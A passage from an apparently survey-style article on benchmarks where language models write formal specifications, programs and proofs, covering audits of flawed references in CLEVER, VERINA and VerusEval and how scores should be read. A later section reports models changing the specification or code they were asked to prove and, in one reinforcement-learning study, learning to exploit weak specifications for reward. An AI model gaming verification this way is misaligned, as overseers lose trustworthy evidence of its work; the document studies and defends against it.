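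Of the 1,730 specifications that compiled, 185 let Frama-C accept an incorrect program. The study classes 74 of these as weak because they require too little to expose the bug. It classes the other 111 as misled because they describe what the faulty program does instead of what the problem requires, so the proof is valid but only confirms the buggy behavior.

One of the study's examples with a correct program shows why models might write specifications that follow the code instead of the problem. A shape starts as a single cell, and each step adds every cell that shares a side with it. The task is to count the cells of the nth shape, and the program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given the problem and the program, it defined the count step by step, as the problem does: start at 1 and add 4(n − 1) at step n. Frama-C could not prove that this equals the program's formula. When GPT-5.5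 was given only the program, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded immediately. That version also allowed n to range from 0 to 32,768, whereas the first version allowed 1 to 100.

A system that keeps any specification that verifies will favor those that copy the code. Across all three models, Frama-C verified 22.7% of the correct programs when the model was given only the code and 18.5% when it was also given the problem.

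In a workflow called RULER, a model judge checks after each round of repair whether the specification already matches the problem, and it can stop the repairs even if verification fails. Adding the judge raised the share of incorrect programs with a faithful specification from 25.0% to 29.5%. But GPT-5.5 did best after the first repair and then got worse, so its judge did not reliably identify good specifications.

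Models were much better at judging the program directly than through a generated specification. In a method called HoarePrompt, a model describes in English what is true at each stage of a program, then decides whether the program meets the requirement. In a test on 557 programs, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the incorrect ones. With a generated specification, the best result for correct programs was 33.2%. The study understates how well generated specifications work on incorrect programs, because it counts an unfaithful specification as a failure even if Frama-C rejected the program.

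### What a judge can and cannot be trusted with

Model judges are cheap to run, and they are the only automatic check here that uses the problem statement. They can examine preconditions and postconditions that cannot be executed, and they do not need a reference specification. Many of the errors they look for are slips in writing the formula rather than misunderstandings of the problem, so a model has a good chance of catching them on a second reading. Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-Codex's Python code on 187 problems for which it had written wrong specifications, and the code was correct for 153 (81.8%).

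That argument fails when the model has misunderstood the problem. If the writer and the judge both take "second largest" to mean 5 in [5, 5, 3], the judge will approve, even if asked ten times. A judge from another company may read the phrase differently, but models trained on similar text can share a misreading. Back-translation does not remove the problem either, because "returns the second largest number" fairly summarizes both the formula that gives 5 and the one that gives 3.

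People can share a misreading too. Sosso and colleagues observe that even direct human evaluation can miss subtle bugs. In their audit of CLEVER, an agent's later attempts to prove a program correct sometimes exposed faults that the equivalence check had missed.

A judge's rejection of a specification deserves more trust than its approval. When a judge rejects a specification, it can give an input and an output that the specification handles wrongly, and if the specification is executable, a computer can confirm how it treats them. An approval comes with no such example to run. Judges are therefore better used to find faults than to certify that there are none.

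### Dividing the work

VeriContest's experts read the specifications before the tests ran. Reading them afterwards would save the experts time. The verifier, the online judge and the positive and negative tests should come first, since they need little attention once set up. A model judge can then propose counterexamples to run as tests.

Comparing several drafts of the same specification could also help. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex attempt each of their 581 problems three times, and on 237 of them, some attempts passed every test and others did not. If two drafts give different verdicts on the same input and output, at least one draft is wrong, and a person can judge that specific case.

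A reviewer with little time should begin with the preconditions, because VeriContest's tests cannot check them and reviewing them is quick. The reviewer compares each stated limit and guarantee with the precondition's clauses, looking first for any that no clause covers and then for clauses that match none of them. Guarantees in the middle of the problem's story are easier to overlook than the list of limits at the end.

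Reviewers should next check the postconditions that cannot be run and the problems with several right answers. VeriContest has 152 such postconditions and at most 92 such problems. At seven minutes each, they would take about 28 hours, compared with 117 for the whole benchmark. For a problem with several right answers, the reviewer should find a second correct solution and check whether the postcondition accepts its output. For a postcondition that cannot be run, it helps to try trivial answers, such as zero, −1 or an empty list, and to check what the specification requires when the condition of each "if" is false. Checking the false case would have exposed the faults in LeetCode 1276, LeetCode 1752 and the original LeetCode 34.

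Two people should review each specification separately and write down their verdicts before discussing them. On VeriContest's preconditions, an expert working alone would on average have missed nearly half of the 14 known faults. The reviewers' disagreements are the most valuable part of the record because they often point to faults. All 13 disputed preconditions were faulty, as were 10 of the 21 disputed postconditions.

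## Errors found in published benchmarks

In VeriContest, 132 specifications were corrected before the benchmark was published. Other benchmarks were published with errors that later users found. The most thorough audit, by Sosso and colleagues, found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 entries in CLEVER, the set of Lean problems that requires a proof of equivalence. Thakur and colleagues present CLEVER as a curated benchmark that avoids specifications that "allow vacuous solutions".

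### How the audit of CLEVER worked

Sosso and colleagues ran three agent systems, built on Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, on every entry. Each agent attempted both of CLEVER's stages, first writing the specification and its equivalence proof, then the program and its correctness proof.

If an agent could not prove that the specifications were equivalent, it had to report whether it had failed to find a proof, whether one of the specifications contradicted the description, or whether both were defensible readings of it. It had to support any claim of an error or ambiguity with an argument, typically a counterexample.

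The final verdicts come from three runs of the Claude system with different prompts. A reference counts as flawed if any run found an error in it. Besides the 80 flawed references, the audit found 13 entries whose description can reasonably be read another way, and 4 that no model can complete because of parts that models aren't allowed to change. These groups overlap slightly, so 95 entries have at least one problem and 66 have none.

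Asking a model to compare its own specification with the reference could bias the verdict in the model's favour, but two other checks reduce this concern. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, which had no part in the final verdicts, between them also found the reference at fault in 77 of 81 entries (the 80, plus one with a faulty helper function). CLEVER's makers then reviewed and accepted every finding.

The number 80 is still not exact, because the line between an error and an unusual reading is unclear. The task in entry 27 is to swap capital and lowercase letters in a string, so "Hello" becomes "hELLO". The reference checks only the case of each letter, so it also accepts "aBCDE" for "Hello". Sosso and colleagues list this as an error but elsewhere call it an uncommon though defensible reading.

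Two of the four infeasible entries depend on mathematical conjectures that were open at the time of the audit. Entry 39, for example, requires a program that returns the nth number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number. Proving that the program works for every n would also prove that there are infinitely many such numbers.

In entry 32, the program must find a root of a polynomial and return it as a rational number, but the only real root of x³ + 2 is irrational. The reference specification avoids this problem by accepting an approximate root, although the English description never mentions approximation. The agents' specifications all required an exact root, so none matched the reference.

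### The kinds of error

Of the 80 flawed references, 48 have a mistake in how the formula is written in Lean, and 34 misstate the problem or leave part of it out. Two have both faults. The first six rows of the table cover the Lean mistakes, and the last four cover errors in stating the problem. Five entries appear in two rows.

| Kind of error | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "And" confused with "implies" | 15 | Entry 152 demands that two input lists have equal length instead of assuming it |
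| Missing parentheses | 12 | Entry 45 does not constrain a triangle's area unless its base is zero |
| "For all" covers cases it should not | 7 | Entry 125 asks for the smallest path but also compares it with paths of the wrong length |
| Subtraction or division of natural numbers | 4 | Entry 153 needs negative scores, but Lean rounds them up to zero |
| Default value for a missing element | 4 | Entry 66 reads the first character of an empty string as "A" |
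| Other slips in Lean | 8 | Entry 12 has "or" in place of "and", so the result need not be the longest string |
| Wrong meaning | 21 | Entry 94 picks the smallest prime instead of the largest |
| Missing requirement | 8 | Entry 79 asks for a binary number but allows other digits |
| Missing edge case | 4 | Entry 5 puts a separator after a list's only element |
| Excessive requirement | 2 | Entry 71 requires more precision than an answer rounded to two decimals can have |

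Entry 152 makes the mistake imagined earlier for the array search, with "and" where "implies" belongs. The input is a list of scores and an equally long list of guesses, and the program returns how far off each guess was. Let P mean that the lists have equal length, and Q that the result contains the right differences. The author should have written the first formula but wrote the second:

- P ⇒ Q
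- P ∧ Q

For the scores [1, 2, 3] and the guesses [1, 2, 5], both formulas accept [0, 0, 2]. For the scores [1, 2] and the guess [1], P is false. The first formula then accepts any result, because the problem never allows such an input. The second rejects every result, so no program can satisfy the specification.

The opposite confusion makes a specification incomplete. In entry 24, the program must return the largest divisor of n that is smaller than n, which is 5 for n = 15. The specification should require the result to divide n, but this condition is in the "if" part instead. When the result is 0, the "if" part is false and the specification requires nothing more, so a program that always returns 0 would pass verification.

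Missing parentheses do similar damage. For a triangle with base a, height h and area r, entry 45 needs two separate rules. In outline, they are:

(a = 0 ⇒ r = 0) ∧ (a ≠ 0 ⇒ r = ah/2)

In Lean, "and" binds more tightly than "implies". Without the first pair of parentheses, Lean reads the formula as follows:

a = 0 ⇒ [r = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 ⇒ r = ah/2)]

The whole statement now applies only when the base is zero, so it accepts an area of 100 for a base of 5 and a height of 3.

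One of the 21 errors of meaning is in entry 47, which asks for the median of a list. For lists of even length, the reference computes the average of the smallest and largest values, so [1, 2, 3, 10] gives 5.5 instead of 2.5. Running almost any correct program on this input would have exposed the mistake, but CLEVER includes Lean programs for only 43 of its entries.

Only four entries come with a complete proof that a program satisfies the reference. The audit found a second defensible reading for two of them. A third, entry 72, has a yes-or-no answer, and its specification accepts a program that always answers no.

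### Why attempts to prove programs correct exposed only half

The agents found most of the errors by comparing specifications. They found far fewer by writing programs from the references and trying to prove the programs correct. At this stage, Claude identified the reference as flawed in 44 of the 81 flawed entries, GPT-5.4 in 41 and Kimi K2.5 in 39. In another 34, 33 and 24 entries respectively, they wrote a program and proved that it satisfied the flawed reference.

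An incomplete reference specification does not cause a proof attempt to fail. Claude completed the proof for 13 of the 17 entries whose error appeared to weaken the specification, compared with 21 of the other 64.

An agent can write a program that matches an unsound reference, and the proof then succeeds even though the program is wrong. For the reference that confuses the median with another average, the program can compute that other average for lists of even length. Proof attempts of this kind reliably expose only specifications that no program can satisfy, such as entry 152.

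In VeriContest, an agent that computed the wrong average would fail the online judge's tests.

### What the audit did to the scores

The audit counted the equivalence proofs that CLEVER's rule requires. It also counted valid specifications, those in which the agent's comparison found no error, whether or not they matched the reference. The table gives each system's best result across its runs.

| Entries out of 161 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
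|---|---|---|---|
| Valid specification | 159 (98.8%) | 150 (93.2%) | 140 (87.0%) |
| Specification proved equivalent to the reference | 67 (41.6%) | 60 (37.3%) | 46 (28.6%) |
| Program proved correct against the reference | 104 (64.6%) | 105 (65.2%) | 77 (47.8%) |
| Both of CLEVER's stages completed | 59 (36.6%) | 56 (34.8%) | 35 (21.7%) |

The first row is weaker evidence than the others because the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, though Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's results. CLEVER's makers confirmed the errors in the references but did not certify the generated specifications.

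Still, errors in the references explain most of the gap between the first two rows. In Claude's first run, 98 comparisons ended with an argued difference. Claude attributed the difference to an error in the reference alone in 66 of them, to an error in its own specification alone in 9, and to errors in both in 1. It found two defensible readings in the other 22.

Claude proved its specification equivalent to the reference for 65 of the 80 entries with no error in the reference or its helper functions. Thirteen of the other 15 are the entries with a second defensible reading. Better instructions raised the number of valid specifications Claude wrote from 147 to 157, but the number it proved equivalent fell from 59 to 56. Sosso and colleagues then asked Claude to write specifications for several readings of each entry it had not yet matched. Only 15 of these 290 specifications were equivalent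 to the reference.

A flawed reference specification can also cause an incorrect specification to receive credit. Entry 95 asks whether all the keys in a dictionary are lowercase or all are uppercase. The reference wrongly lets digits count as both. GPT-5.4 made the same mistake in its first specification, proved it equivalent to the reference and received credit. When it later saw the test cases, it identified the error.

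The rise from 1 completed entry in the original evaluation to 59 reflects newer models, but also better tools and more time. The limit in the original evaluation was ten minutes per entry, whereas Claude and GPT-5.4 had up to an hour for each task and Kimi K2.5 had up to four hours.

Scores are much higher without the faulty references. Claude wrote a valid specification and proved a program correct against it for 151 of the 157 feasible entries (96.2%). This figure also depends on the agents' judgement of which specifications are valid. If that judgement is roughly right, CLEVER's problems are no longer hard for the best systems, and its low scores come mainly from its faulty references.

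### What testing found and missed

Feng and colleagues applied property-based testing to the references in CLEVER and VERINA. They ran LeetProof's three checks on each benchmark's own test cases and reported 18 problems in CLEVER. Sixteen were postconditions that seemed too loose, one was possibly wrong, and one was a bug in a reference program.

Fourteen of these 18 entries are among the 80 that the audit calls flawed, so testing missed the other 66. Testing also flagged four entries that the audit did not. In entries 29 and 30, the reference lets the program return the right elements in any order. The audit considers this a defensible reading, but the tests treat any second answer as an error. The third entry is the one with the bug in the reference program, which does not concern the specification. In the fourth, entry 96, only GPT-5.4 also judged the reference faulty.

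Even in the 14 shared entries, the two teams may have found different errors. Feng and colleagues describe entry 44, which converts a number to another base, as too loose, while Sosso and colleagues report that no program can satisfy it when the base is 0.

Several features of the tests explain why they missed so much:

- **Ordinary inputs:** Many slips matter only on unusual inputs, such as an empty string or two lists of unequal length. If the benchmark's test cases include no such input, the tests can't reveal the error.
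- **Few right answers to check:** A misreading shows up only if a test case has a right answer that the specification rejects. The reference for the median is wrong only for lists of even length.
- **Formulas that cannot be run:** Thakur and colleagues deliberately wrote CLEVER's specifications in a form that a computer cannot execute, which probably made testing harder. Entry 72 accepts "no" when the right answer is "yes", which a test that flips the answer should catch, but it is not among the 18.

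Sosso and colleagues suggest that authors could catch slips in Lean automatically by combining property-based testing with a model judge. Testing alone does not seem to be enough, since comparing the two lists shows that it flagged only 9 of the 48 entries with such slips. It would probably do better with deliberately invalid inputs, because a specification like the one in entry 152 rejects every answer to them.

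A proof attempt by Claude cost $2.26 on average, so one attempt at each of CLEVER's entries would cost about $360. A benchmark's makers could afford that, but they would also have to check the results. Testing is much cheaper. Feng and colleagues tested both benchmarks on one laptop within a day.

Twelve of the 16 faulty references in VERINA have a postcondition that is too loose, and the other four have one that is wrong. VERINA's references are probably better than CLEVER's, not just examined by fewer people. LeetProof's specifications were provably equivalent to the reference for 150 of 188 VERINA problems, whereas Claude's were provably equivalent for only 67 of 161 CLEVER problems. Ye and colleagues report that every VERINA problem also has a reference program and an extensive set of tests, which make errors easier to find.

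The evaluation code can also contain errors. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) re-examined 756 results for model-written specifications of VERINA's problems. The original evaluation recorded 469 as not passing, but the evaluation code contained errors in 357 of these cases (76.1%). The records for the other 112 did not contain enough evidence to confirm an error in the specification.

### Errors in collected and translated specifications

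For the vericoding benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successful solutions for each language and source, at most about 125 in all. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. Many Verus specifications were weak because of translation errors, including in the tasks on very large numbers. Some of the weak Lean specifications came from the original sources.

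These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark. The sample includes only successful solutions, so weak specifications, which are easier to satisfy, are more likely to appear in it, and specifications that no program can satisfy never appear. The sample also gives each source equal weight, although some sources have ten times as many tasks as others.

Bursuc and colleagues say that the faulty specifications are still valid tasks, only different from the intended ones. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure whether a model can satisfy a given formula, but less so if success is treated as evidence that the model can write a correct program for the original problem.

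Reusing specifications from older benchmarks also spreads their errors. The vericoding benchmark reuses specifications from CLEVER and VERINA, and VerusEval reuses tasks from the vericoding benchmark. An error corrected in the original benchmark can remain in the later ones.

Wang and colleagues used model-generated specifications to look for errors in VerusEval's references. They selected a reference for review if it was vacuous, if a vacuous generated specification was at least as strong in its precondition or postcondition, or if specifications from at least three models repeatedly appeared stronger than the reference in the same way.

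This produced 61 references. Two judges compared each one with its program and agreed on 57, and an expert made the final decision on all of them. The expert labelled 36 as candidate defects:

- 20 leave out something that the program guarantees.
- 7 state a condition incorrectly.
- 6 are vacuous.
- 3 omit a property that a Verus specification cannot express.

These errors are only candidates, because the reviewers compared the specifications with the programs, not with the original problem statements. A specification may deliberately leave out something the program happens to do.

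One reference specification seems clearly wrong. The program should return the smallest element of an array, but the specification does not require the result to be in the array, so it could accept 1 for [3, 5]. According to a comment in the file, this requirement was lost in translation from Dafny. Five models generated specifications for this task that Verus accepted, and all 11 of these included the requirement.

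Wang and colleagues added the missing condition to the reference specification, and Verus accepted the unchanged program with some extra loop invariants. Ten of the 11 generated specifications were then provably equivalent to the reference. The other failed only because the comparison also covers empty arrays, which the problem does not allow.

Agreement between models is a good way to choose which references to review, but it should not determine the result of the review, because several models may add the same unnecessary rule, such as a particular order for the output. The method also misses a faulty reference if the models repeat its mistake.

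### Comparing the error rates

| Benchmark | Method | Examined | Reported problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | Comparison by agents, accepted by the makers | All 161 references | 80 (49.7%) |
| CLEVER | Property-based testing | All 161 entries | 18 (11.2%), including one program bug |
| VERINA | Property-based testing | All 189 references | 13 (6.9%) |
| VERINA | Testing, equivalence proofs and inspection | 188 of the 189 compared for equivalence | 16 (8.5% of the 189) |
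| Vericoding benchmark | Inspection of successful solutions | At most about 125 solutions | About 9% too weak, another 15% badly translated |
| VerusEval | Review of suspicious references | 61 of 762 references | 36 candidates (59% of those reviewed) |

These rates are a poor basis for ranking the benchmarks. The two results for CLEVER alone differ by a factor of more than four. The 59% for VerusEval comes from references chosen because they looked suspicious. The 36 candidate errors are 4.7% of all 762 references, but nobody reviewed the other 701 in the same way, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because some candidates may not be errors.

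### Which benchmarks have been corrected

Feng and colleagues say that VERINA's developers have addressed 15 of the 16 reported errors, with the last still under review. One proposed change concerns a task that takes a number and a list of primes and asks for the exponents in the number's prime factorization. The task has no answer for the number 12 and the list [2], because the list lacks 3. The change adds a precondition that the list must contain every prime that divides the number.

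CLEVER's corrections are taking longer. Thakur and colleagues, who made the benchmark, acknowledged the 18 problems found by property-based testing but had not released fixes when Feng and colleagues wrote. They had partly patched the benchmark after earlier experiments by Sosso and colleagues, and they are now adding the audit's corrections to the next release. In July 2026, their copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, still had a data file about a year old.

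Bursuc and colleagues deliberately keep some faulty specifications in the vericoding benchmark. They put those that do not compile in a separate folder, but weak specifications that compile remain among the ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues report only one repair to VerusEval.

Until CLEVER's new release appears, users can exclude the faulty entries with the list that Sosso and colleagues published. This leaves 78 feasible entries with sound references, including 12 whose descriptions can reasonably be read in two ways.

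## How models are scored, and what the scores mean

The best systems can now prove nearly every statement in these benchmarks, which makes errors in the statements matter more. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had proved that every program in VeriContest meets its specification. The best model in the original evaluation, by Xie and colleagues, scored 13.82%. Systems that must also write the specification have scored far lower, though the newest such result comes from an older model.

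### Scores in late 2026

Two other systems have solved almost all the tasks in the smaller Lean benchmarks. EasyProver, described in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), is built around Anthropic's Fable 5 and lets agents delegate parts of a proof to other agents. The other, described in *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026), used a cheaper open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and cost about six cents per VERINA task.

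| Benchmark | What the system writes | Newest result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriContest | Proof | All 1,007 problems, in Lean (October 2026) | 13.82%, in Verus, one attempt |
| VeriContest, LeetCode part | Specification, program and proof | 7.79% of attempts (November 2026) | 5.51%, one attempt |
| VERINA | Proof | 188 of 189 with Eureka (November 2026) | 4.9%, one attempt (2025) |
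| AlgoVeri | Program and proof | All 77 with Eureka (November 2026) | 11.7% in Lean, eight rounds |
| CLEVER | Proof or refutation | 113 of 143 with EasyProver (October 2026) | 54.0% proved |

CLEVER has 161 problems, but only 143 of them translate to the version of Lean that EasyProver uses. About half of CLEVER's references are flawed, so some proofs for these problems may be about the wrong requirement.

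Eureka proved that the statement in the last VERINA task is false because it lacks a necessary precondition. A strong prover can expose a missing precondition in this way, but not a postcondition that is too loose.

The VeriContest result needs more careful interpretation because the proofs are in Lean. Serbanuta and colleagues, whose company makes the tool they tested, first had to restate every Verus specification in Lean, and a looser restatement would be easier to prove. VeriContest's tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 restatements. The team checked another 171 individually and reviewed only a sample of 40 from the remaining 178. These reviews found no restatement that was wrong or weakened.

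Claude Opus 5.5 also attempted the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. VeriContest's Verus proofs had been public since May 2026, so the model may have seen some in training. It can't have seen the Lean proofs, which were new.

The Lean proofs confirm with a second verifier that the accepted programs satisfy their specifications. Like the Verus proofs, they are not evidence that the specifications are complete.

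Vempaty and colleagues ran VCG with Claude Opus 4.7, making ten attempts at each of 687 LeetCode problems. Of the 6,870 attempts, 535 (7.79%) produced programs that passed the specification checks. This rate is only loosely comparable with GPT-5.5's 5.51% because only VCG could repair its work. Neither figure measures what the models of late 2026 can do.

The published totals for the vericoding benchmark date from September 2025, and current models would probably do much better. Bursuc and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least one of nine models solved it, with five attempts allowed for most tasks. By that count, the models solved 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. The best single model in Lean, GPT-5, solved 17.9%, and *AutoSpec* (2026) still listed that score in its comparison of benchmarks in November 2026. The Lean tasks include VERINA's, of which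 the nine models together solved 25.4%. *P³* (2026) reports that by August 2026, Gemini 3 Pro could write a verified program for 72.0% of VERINA's tasks.

Harder benchmarks are appearing as scores on the existing ones approach the maximum. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues generated statements about programs translated from Rust, and EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 within 30 minutes per statement. In *Vero* (2026), agents must write and verify whole software projects, and the strongest agent completed 27 of 43. Vero's formal audit checks that each specification can be satisfied but not that it describes the intended behavior, so people review every specification.

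### What counts as success in VeriContest

VeriContest tests each skill separately and then all of them together:

| Task | The model receives | The answer succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The English problem statement | Its precondition is equivalent to the reference, and its postcondition accepts the right outputs and rejects the wrong ones in the tests |
| Code | The statement, the reference specification, or both | The program passes every positive test within one second per test |
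| Proof | The reference specification and code | Verus accepts the proof with `--no-cheating`, and the specification and code are unchanged |
| End to end | The English problem statement | The specification and code pass the checks above, and Verus accepts the proof |

GPT-5.5 compares a model's precondition with the reference by trying to prove that each implies the other, with up to five rounds of repair. GPT-5.5 is also one of the models under evaluation, but Verus checks the proofs, so it can't pass its own preconditions with an invalid proof. If the proofs fail, experts compare the preconditions by hand. They do the same for postconditions that Post2Exe cannot turn into a program.

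Xie and colleagues tested ten models on all 1,006 problems. Each model had one attempt and no tools. These are the results for six of them, with code written from the English statement:

| Model | Specification | Code | Proof | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.16% | 97.51% | 13.82% | 6.76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.56% | 94.14% | 12.92% | 3.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.24% | 95.43% | 12.52% | 3.58% |
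| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.30% | 93.84% | 13.52% | 3.48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.13% | 92.05% | 5.47% | 1.29% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.40% | 82.50% | 4.57% | 0.20% |

The top four proof scores are too close to rank, because the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's score (11.7% to 16.0%) includes the other three scores. GPT-5.5's lead on specifications is far too large to be due to chance.

The end-to-end scores are far lower than the code scores. GPT-5.5 scored 6.76% end to end, and multiplying its three separate scores gives about 7.7%, so its result is roughly what we would expect if its failures at the three skills were unrelated.

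A formal specification made it harder for the models to write code. GPT-5.5's score fell from 97.51% to 77.44% when it received the reference specification in place of the English statement, and to 84.49% when it received both. Models often copied types such as `int` and `nat` into the program, which caused syntax errors because Verus allows these types only in specifications and proofs. They also tended to turn "for all" and "there exists" directly into loops that were too slow. These failures don't mean that the specifications are wrong or unclear.

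### A verified program that proved only the length of its answer

Claude Opus 4.7's answer to LeetCode 34, the correct search whose postcondition required only that the result have two elements, shows why the end-to-end task needs separate specification checks. VeriContest's checks gave these results:

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verus checks the proof | Pass | The program always returns two elements |
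| The program runs on the positive tests | Pass | The program is correct |
| The postcondition runs on the positive tests | Pass | Every right answer has two elements |
| The postcondition runs on the negative tests | Fail | It accepts wrong pairs such as [−9, −8] |
| Proofs compare the precondition with the reference | Fail | It allows unsorted arrays and numbers outside the stated range |

A benchmark that used only the first two checks would have counted this as a verified solution. The code is correct, but almost all the evidence for that would have come from the tests rather than the proof.

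GPT-5.5 failed the same problem for a better reason. Its precondition required a sorted array, and its postconditions required the positions to lie within the array and hold the target. Verus rejected the proof because it did not establish that if the middle element is less than the target, every element before it is too. This follows from the array being sorted, but the proof did not adequately connect that fact to the loop invariant.

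Both attempts score zero end to end. If scoring counted only verifier acceptance and passed tests, Claude Opus 4.7 would have beaten GPT-5.5 on this problem because its specification guaranteed less.

### Models that change what they were asked to prove

GPT-5.5 failed about 312 problems in the proof task by changing the given specification or code. These were 36.0% of its failures and more than twice the 139 problems it solved. Xie and colleagues don't separate loosened postconditions from harmless edits to the code, so the figure can't be taken as a count of attempts to cheat. With either kind of change, Verus would be checking a different statement from the one the benchmark set.

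Benchmarks have several ways to prevent a model from passing by altering the specification or skipping the proof. VeriContest compares each answer with the original. Bursuc and colleagues let the model fill only marked gaps in a file, then search its text for shortcuts such as `sorry`. They also prepared for a model that opens a comment in one gap and closes it in the next, which would turn the specification in between into a comment, but no model did this.

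Eureka and EasyProver use a Lean tool called Comparator. It builds the original file and the completed one separately, then checks that the statement and every definition it depends on are the same in both. The definitions matter because a model could leave "the result is sorted" untouched and redefine "sorted" so that it is true of every list. Comparator also rejects proofs that rely on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

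The rule on axioms can change a score by itself. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks under the benchmark's own rules. Excluding proofs that used disallowed axioms reduced its score to 96 at high effort and 89 at low effort.

These safeguards don't help if the original specification is too loose, because a model can exploit it without changing it. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks. In a new run that also let the model respond to error messages, the pass rate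 rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, which is lower than 58.1% but better evidence of skill.

### One prompt or many attempts with tools

Xie and colleagues' main results come from a single answer per problem. To see how much this matters, they gave six models more chances at the proof task on a representative set of 200 problems. Verus's error messages helped GPT-5.5 much more than extra attempts did. It solved 20.5% of the problems with ten independent attempts and 48.5% with ten rounds of repair, in which it saw its previous proof and the error messages.

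The software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT* compares several programs that manage an agent's files, commands and conversation. At the same low effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 67 of 100 tasks with one program and all 100 with another. The difference was smaller in *P³*, where Gemini 3 Pro solved 59.3% of VERINA's tasks as an ordinary agent and 72.0% when it planned the program and the proof together.

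Tools can't make up for a weak model, though. In one experiment by Serbanuta and colleagues, several models tried to prove ten VeriContest theorems under the same conditions, at five effort settings. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none in 43 attempts. Its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every setting except the lowest.

The rise in VeriContest scores from 13.82% to 100% has at least two causes, newer models and the chance to revise a proof. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 18 of the 50 problems with the longest proofs on its first attempt, which suggests that the model itself is much stronger than earlier ones. It solved 49 within ten attempts, which shows the value of feedback. Serbanuta and colleagues warn against comparing their 71% acceptance rate at the first official check with a single-prompt score, because their agents could run Lean freely before submitting.

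Feedback is safe in the proof task because the specification is fixed, but in the end-to-end task a model can respond to an error message by weakening its own specification.

### Syntax errors and faulty evaluation code

A model can understand a problem and still get a low specification score because of syntax errors. Of GPT-5.5's 431 failures on VeriContest's specification task, about 312 (72.3%) were syntax errors. Verus could read only about 694 of its specifications, and 575 of those (83%) passed. Counting only the specifications Verus could read raises Claude Opus 4.7's score from 27% to about 42%.

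Failing specifications that Verus cannot read is fair, since nobody can use them, but it means the score mixes knowledge of Verus's notation with the ability to state what a problem requires. An agent that can run Verus would catch most syntax errors itself, whereas an incomplete postcondition produces no error message. The 83% may also overstate GPT-5.5's ability, because some of the unreadable specifications would have been wrong even with their syntax fixed.

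Evaluation code can record a failure when it has not tested the specification at all. *Beyond Type-checking* found such errors in 357 of the 469 recorded VERINA failures. For one task, removing the duplicates from a list and sorting it, the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a specification that required an ascending list with no duplicates and the same members as the input. This specification rules out the wrong answer [2, 2, 5] for the input [5, 2, 2, 5]. But Lean could not find a way to evaluate the formula, so the evaluation code recorded that the specification had accepted none of the five right outputs and rejected none of the 15 wrong ones.

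Of the 654 results recorded as a pass or failure, 185 (28%) were passes. The pass rate is 62% among the 297 results without an error in the evaluation code. The true rate could differ from both, because the errors were not random and the 112 remaining failures are unconfirmed.

The errors also distorted the comparison between methods, making VERINA's own prompts look useless when judged by pass rates alone. With those prompts, the model produced 173 specifications that Lean accepted as well formed, but none passed the tests. All 165 of its recorded failures came with errors in the evaluation code. With CLEVER's prompts, the same model had 95 passes and 11 such errors.

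### When a test score is an upper bound

The share of specifications that pass a set of tests is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the share that match their problems only if the tests are right. People often treat it as an upper bound because tests can miss faults and let wrong specifications pass, but a wrong test can also reject a correct specification.

Let F be the set of generated specifications that match their problems, and A the set that the evaluation accepts. The score is an upper bound if every member of F is also in A:

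F ⊆ A, and therefore |F| ≤ |A|

Suppose a model writes 100 specifications, of which 60 are faithful. If the tests accept all 60 and 15 faulty ones, the score is 75%, an upper bound on the true rate of 60%. If mistakes in the tests then cause 20 of the faithful specifications to fail, the score falls to 55%, below the true rate.

Several kinds of mistake can do this:

- A positive test contains a wrong output, which a faithful specification rejects.
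- A negative test contains a right output, which a faithful specification accepts.
- The reference precondition is wrong, so a correct precondition is not equivalent to it.
- The evaluation code fails or runs out of time and records a failure.

In VeriContest, the second kind is the most likely, because some problems allow several answers. An earlier version of the benchmark excluded 61 problems from the evaluation because their outputs need a special checker. The current evaluation covers all 1,006 problems and appears to include most of those 61. If good specifications failed on all 61, GPT-5.5's score of 57.16% would be about six points too low. The bound is firmer for Verus-SpecGym, whose labels come from Codeforces' own checkers.

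Even a valid upper bound can be far above the true value. *Beyond Type-checking* shows this with a task that asks for any integer y greater than a given integer x. The postcondition y > x accepts all six correct outputs in the tests and rejects all six wrong ones. Changing the precondition to "false" leaves both scores perfect, although the specification is now vacuous. A separate test of valid inputs gives this specification a score of zero. VeriContest would catch the fault by comparing the precondition with its reference, if the reference is correct.
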